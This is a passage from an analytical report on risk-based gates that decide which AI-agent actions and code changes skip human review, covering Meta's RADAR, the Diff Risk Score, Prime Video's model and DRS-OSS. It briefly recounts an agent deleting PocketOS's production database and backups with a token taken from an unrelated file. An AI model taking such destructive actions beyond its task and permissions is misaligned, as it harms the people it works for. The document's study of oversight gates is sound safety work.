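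Moving from the first version of the prompt to the fullest raises the catch rate from 45.0% to 75.8%, but it also leads to about 6 more wrongful rejections per 100 harmless requests. At $100 each, those rejections cost about $5.80 per action. In the $50,000 example, the higher catch rate prevents another $15.40 of loss per action, so the fuller prompt is worthwhile. With a possible loss of $10,000, it would prevent only about $3.10 and wouldn't be worthwhile. The catch and rejection rates could change a good deal in real use, where far fewer than half of the requests are unsafe.

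For the PocketOS deletion, a prompt based on this evidence would have shown the exact `volumeDelete` request, the user's routine staging task and the unrelated file where the agent found the token. It would also have stated that the combined effect was to delete the production database and its attached backups. The gate should gather these facts itself. Hossain and colleagues build their statement from recorded tool calls rather than the agent's account. Their volunteers saw only correct statements, so nobody knows how often people would notice a wrong one.

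The prompt should probably also state whether the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues recommend this because practitioners already consider reversibility when they decide, but they didn't test whether including it in the prompt improves decisions. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that previewing an action's effects is useful, but they also leave this for future studies to test.

Reviewing even a good prompt takes time and attention. At 33 seconds each, a person would need more than six and a half hours to review the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, and by the fiftieth might be approving most of them without reading. A prompt this detailed is practical only for a small number of actions, such as deleting a production volume, where the possible loss justifies half a minute of full attention.

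## Release of code changes by predicted risk at Meta

Code reviewers also have more code than they can read carefully. At Meta, the number of code changes, or diffs, per developer rose 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), published in May 2026, which lets some diffs *land*, or join the company's shared code base, without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) explains how RADAR selects them.

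### One AI-written diff

Meta's coding agent RACER can write a diff by following a *runbook*, a prepared prompt for one type of change. For example, it might use a runbook for removing dead code to delete a function no other code uses.

RADAR first identifies where a diff came from. Some automated changes come from a fixed program, such as one that updates every call to an old function. Once Meta has approved such a program, its diffs skip the risk score and the model-based review. RACER uses a language model, whose output varies, so each of its diffs needs its own checks.

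RADAR next checks whether the runbook is eligible. The runbook must have a good track record and must not have reached its daily limit. A denylist blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that automation doesn't change the testing system without a person noticing.

Static checks then apply fixed rules to the code. A diff needs human review if it touches open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on corporate financial reporting. For diffs by human authors, RADAR also has lists of forbidden phrases and file names.

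If the diff passes, RADAR compares its *Diff Risk Score* with a threshold that depends on the diff's source. The score predicts whether the diff will cause a production incident.

| Source | Diffs that can qualify |
|---|---|
| **Human author, by default** | Safest 5% |
| **Automated source without special approval** | Safest 20% |
| **Approved runbook** | Safest 50% |
| **Approved fixed program** | All, without a score |

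A language model then reads the code. It can accept the diff only if every change belongs to a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If the model finds even one risk signal, such as a logic error or an exposed password, the diff goes to a person.

The last step is deterministic validation, meaning checks that give the same result each time, such as builds and tests. Adams and colleagues give few details of this step for AI-written diffs. For diffs written by people, the results of automated builds and tests must be in an "allowed state". The dead-code diff then lands after a set period unless a person rejects it first.

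A diff by a human author can land once it passes similar checks. A person reviews it afterwards, unless it also passes stricter checks that waive the review. It makes sense for the threshold to be lower for people (5%) than for approved runbooks (50%), because a runbook makes the same kind of change repeatedly and a person's diffs are harder to predict.

Each part of Meta can set its own thresholds. One organization relaxed its threshold for automated diffs so much that the score effectively no longer limited them, and relied on the model-based review instead. RADAR's overall results therefore can't show how well the score works by itself.

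### A percentile learned from past incidents

After a serious fault in production, Meta's engineers identify the trigger and, if it was a diff, record which one. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) used these records to train several versions of the Diff Risk Score. The training data contained 855,282 diffs, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused an incident.

The best version was a language model that had already learned from Meta's earlier code changes. It reads a diff's title, test plan and code. During training, each diff ended with a 1 if it had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't, and the model learned to generate that digit. The score for a new diff comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the two digits. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* also describes this scoring method.

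Abreu and colleagues tested the model on 181,052 later diffs, 305 of which had caused incidents. The table compares it with the simpler statistical model Meta used at the time, which relied on facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience.

| Diffs flagged as riskiest | Incidents caught by the simpler model | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 18.7% | 26.2% |
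| **10%** | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| **50%** | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Meta first used such scores to decide which diffs to hold back during busy periods. RADAR instead uses them to select the lowest-risk diffs, and a threshold at the 50th percentile admits the half ranked safest. In this test, that half still contained 11.5% of the incidents, or about 35. Its rate was roughly one incident in 2,600 diffs, compared with one in 335 in the riskier half.

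A percentile ranks a diff's risk against that of other diffs, so it depends on which diffs Meta includes and doesn't give the probability of an incident. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta calculated the cutoff for code freezes from three to six months of earlier diffs. If RADAR works the same way and agents begin to write riskier code, fewer than half of their diffs will pass at first. Once Meta recalculates the cutoff from the new diffs, half will pass again, even though the average diff is riskier than before.

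### The track record of an automated source

RADAR can land a runbook's diffs only if the runbook has a clean record over the previous 60 days. It must have caused no production incidents and had few diffs reverted (undone) or rejected. It must also have landed a minimum number of diffs. Adams and colleagues don't give that minimum or the limits for reverts and rejections.

This record describes the source of a change rather than the change itself, so if two runbooks wrote the same diff, RADAR would block the diff from the runbook with a history of reverts. That is reasonable when the reverts reveal a fault in the prompt that no single diff shows.

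Sixty days without an incident can still be weak evidence that a runbook is safe. A runbook limited to 10 diffs a day could produce at most 600 in that time. Even if all 600 landed and none caused an incident, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5% at 95% confidence, three times the average in Abreu and colleagues' test. Showing that the rate was below that average would take nearly 1,800 incident-free diffs. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents, so they probably reveal a bad runbook sooner.

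A new runbook's record also comes from a period when people are still reviewing its diffs. If reviewers correct one diff in twenty before it lands, the runbook may have no incidents and few reverts, but similar mistakes would land once the reviews stopped. The limit on rejections helps only if reviewers reject faulty diffs instead of asking RACER to revise them. At the time of the study, only 59% of RACER's changes landed without human revisions. The record would be more useful if it also counted the revisions that fixed real faults.

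If Meta moved a runbook to a new language model, the runbook's record from the previous 60 days would mostly describe the old model. An operator could then reset the record, or at least return the runbook to the stricter 20% threshold.

Daily limits contain the damage if a runbook's good record turns out to be misleading. They range from 10 diffs to 2,000 for a runbook with an established record. At the 2,000 limit, a newly introduced fault could spread through that many diffs in a day.

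### Why low incident rates don't prove the gate safe

Adams and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| **Diffs reviewed by RADAR** | 535,290 |
| **Diffs landed by RADAR** | 331,720 |
| **Current approval rate** | 60.31% |
| **Revert rate** | One third of the rate for other diffs |
| **Incident rate** | One fiftieth of the rate for other diffs |

RADAR can clearly operate at this scale. The two ratios are much weaker evidence that removing human review is safe, because RADAR selects diffs that are unlikely to cause problems. The ratios could be low even if removing review made those diffs riskier.

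The test of the Diff Risk Score gives an estimate of part of this effect. Sorting by the score alone produced a safer half with about one eighth of the incident rate of the riskier half. RADAR then removes further dangerous diffs by excluding sensitive areas, requiring track records and rejecting anything with a risk signal. These filters could explain much of the remaining gap, even if human review would have prevented incidents that RADAR missed.

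The ratios also look better because they are calculated over all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land. If all the reverts and incidents came from the diffs it landed, the revert rate for those would be a little over half the rate for other diffs, and the incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate for other diffs.

Using the score to remove review is also a problem because the diffs in the training data had generally passed Meta's normal peer review before they landed. A low score therefore predicts few incidents among diffs that people have reviewed. If reviewers routinely catch one kind of mistake, the training data will contain few examples of the damage it causes, and the model may rate diffs with that mistake as safe.

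The most relevant safety evidence is in a footnote. Experts examined every RADAR incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have detected any of the faults, though the footnote's wording is unclear. This is the right comparison because it considers what would have happened to the same diffs under human review. But the experts worked for Meta and knew how each case had ended, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or describe how the experts reached their judgments.

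A randomized experiment would be better. Meta could send a random half of the diffs RADAR approved to human reviewers anyway and compare the results. The experiment would have to be large because incidents are so rare. If RADAR's incident rate is one fiftieth of the 0.17% in the earlier test, each group would need roughly 700,000 diffs to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Reverts are more common, so an experiment that counted them instead could be much smaller.

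Meta has run such an experiment on the riskiest 5% of diffs. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 of these diffs into two groups. Diffs in one group got an extra reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to land them without resolving the risk. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while processing time rose by only 0.45%. These results are promising, but the experiment didn't measure incidents, and authors could have lowered the score without making the code safer.

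### Moving the threshold from 25% to 50%

Meta relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds from the 25th to the 50th percentile. A before-and-after comparison could show whether this doubled the number of eligible diffs and led to more incidents. However, Adams and colleagues give the approval rate only after the change (60.31%), so the size of any increase is unknown. Meta was also adding new automated sources during the rollout, which could have changed the approval rate by itself.

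The safety figures also don't isolate the effect of the wider threshold, because the revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 diffs, not just those after the change. Adams and colleagues conclude that the wider threshold was not associated with worse safety, but their published figures don't rule out a substantial increase in risk. Suppose the safest quarter of diffs causes 1 incident per 100,000 and the next quarter causes 5. The newly admitted diffs would be five times as risky as the old ones, but the two quarters together would cause 3 incidents per 100,000, still less than one fiftieth of the 170 per 100,000 in Abreu and colleagues' test.

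Readers can't judge the new threshold unless Meta publishes the incident rate for diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles, because the change affects only those diffs.

The other comparison uses *difference-in-differences* to estimate RADAR's effect on review time. This method measures how much an outcome changes in a group that gets a new treatment and subtracts the change in a group that doesn't. If review became five hours faster for AI-written diffs after RADAR and two hours faster for similar diffs without it, the method would attribute three hours to RADAR. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that sped up both groups equally, such as a new review tool. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Adams and colleagues don't publish the full model others would need to check this.

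The paper reports that RADAR "reduces median time to close by over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. This may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter. If they instead took 3.3 times as long, RADAR's time would be about 70% shorter. The other reported figure, a 35% fall in the median time that diffs spend waiting for and undergoing review, is possible.

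Skipping review very likely saves some time, since the diff doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. But the difference-in-differences analysis doesn't cover reverts or incidents, so it provides no evidence on safety.

### Prime Video and DRS-OSS

Amazon's Prime Video stops all code deployments during major live events, such as American football games, although only about 5% of its commits lead to recorded incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that would flag risky commits for people and let most others go ahead.

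The risk predictor uses 28 features of each code change and no information about the change's author or history, which protects developers' privacy and lets the predictor work on new projects. The features include the number of lines changed, the complexity of the code, the type of change and the number of style rules it breaks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracts most of the features, and a conventional model that combines many decision trees uses them to predict the risk.

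Kurup and colleagues tested this on 2,980 commits, 149 of which had caused incidents. The model had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. It flagged about 127 commits, of which 117 had caused incidents, and missed 32 others that had. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with six labeled examples and no decision trees, caught almost as many, but its precision was only 15.7%, so people would have had to examine about 740 commits.

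The decision trees learned from thousands of labeled commits, so the gap doesn't show that language models are bad at this task. At Meta, the language model also did worse than the simpler statistical model until Abreu and colleagues trained it on past incidents, and then it did better. Both studies suggest that a general ability to read code isn't enough to predict which changes will cause incidents.

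The size of a change predicted its risk poorly. A model with only the size features scored 0.565 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while one with only the features of the code's structure scored 0.809. A gate that released every short diff would therefore miss many risky changes, just as it would miss the hotel's one-line encryption change.

*DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) presents a free tool that other teams can install and retrain. Its default model was trained on 106,674 commits to 14 open-source Apache projects, and takes as input the commit message, the diff and facts such as the author's experience. The table compares DRS-OSS with the other two.

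| | Diff Risk Score | Prime Video | DRS-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it predicts** | Production incident | Production incident | Bug |
| **Share of harmful changes** | 0.17% of test data | 5% of the data | 26% of the data |
| **Test cases** | Later than the training data | Random sample of the same period | Later than the training data |
| **Precision** | Not reported | 92.6% | 49.1% |
| **Recall** | 88.5% if it flags half of all diffs | 78.8% | 84.0% |

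The Prime Video results look best, but the test was easier in two ways. Random sampling lets a model learn from June's commits and then predict an incident in April, whereas a gate can learn only from earlier commits. Kurup and colleagues plan to run the model during live events without acting on its predictions, which will be a fairer test. Risky commits were also fairly common in their data. With the same error rates but only 0.17% risky commits, as at Meta, precision would fall from 92.6% to about 29%.

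DRS-OSS predicts bugs, most of which never cause an outage. Its labels are also less certain than Meta's. Abreu and colleagues note that most published research relies on guessing which change introduced a fault by working backward from a later fix, while Meta's engineers identify the cause directly.

In the DRS-OSS test, the 30% of commits that the tool ranked riskiest included 86.4% of the commits that introduced bugs, so the tool could help a small team decide where to review first. It would be much less suitable for releasing the other 70% without review, because if 15% of all commits introduced a bug, about 3 in every 100 released commits would still introduce one.

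### Risk learned from outcomes and risk written as rules

Before Meta used risk models for code freezes, experts listed the folders they considered dangerous, and any diff that touched one faced extra restrictions. Mockus and colleagues applied these rules to past diffs and compared the rules with two learned models that held back the same number of diffs.

| Method | Diffs held | Incidents caught |
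|---|---|---|
| **Experts' list of folders** | 27.3% | 38.5% |
| **Model of risky files** | 27.3% | 56.0% |
| **Model of risky diffs** | 27.3% | 60.8% |

Holding diffs at random would have caught about 27% of incidents. The experts' rules caught more than that, but the models did much better. A rule about a folder treats a corrected comment the same as a rewritten payment function. The models could learn which files had been involved in earlier incidents, which was one of the strongest predictors.

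Learned risk scores can be hard to interpret, however. In the diff model, more reviewers predicted a higher risk of an incident. Mockus and colleagues explain that engineers often sense which changes are dangerous and ask more people to review them. An engineer could therefore lower a change's score by removing reviewers, so Meta avoids deploying models that seem to give lower scores for less review or testing.

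The score also doesn't reflect the size of the loss, because every incident has the same label in training, whether it lasts five minutes or destroys data. In the safest half of diffs, about one in 2,600 causes an incident. If a review costs $20 and catches a fifth of harmful diffs, catching one takes about 13,000 reviews, so review is worthwhile only if an incident would cost more than about $260,000. Review is probably not worthwhile for a diff that affects an internal chart, but it may be for one that affects advertising bills. Both diffs could have the same percentile, so the gate needs a rule or a separate estimate to tell them apart.

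Rare disasters are difficult to count and difficult for a model to learn to predict because there are few examples of them. PocketOS's history before April 2026 would probably have given a model no example of an agent deleting the production volume. A person who can imagine that accident can write a rule that holds every volume deletion for human review, even without a past example. RADAR's exclusions work this way, requiring human review of financial reporting code even if no diff to it has ever caused an incident.

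Abreu and colleagues also tested their model on a part of Meta whose code it hadn't been trained on. The half of diffs it rated riskiest there contained 88.8% of 160 incidents, so a model trained on one code base can work on another. It is less clear whether the model works as well on code written by agents, because its training data ended in May 2023, before agents wrote much of Meta's code, and the test didn't compare human and AI authors. Kurup and colleagues argue that their features apply to AI-written code because complexity is the same whoever wrote it. That is plausible, but an agent may make mistakes in simple, tidy code that a person rarely would.

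Configuration changes also need their own data. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that these changes cause another large share of the company's incidents. It describes separate models for them, which are at an earlier stage than the Diff Risk Score.

A successful gate can also distort the next model's training data. If Meta holds every diff to a payments folder and careful review prevents every incident, the new data will contain many payments diffs and no failures. A model trained to predict only incidents may then rate the folder as safe and stop holding its diffs. Meta could reduce this problem by also recording the faults that reviewers find before a diff lands, and by having people review a random sample of the diffs that RADAR would otherwise release.
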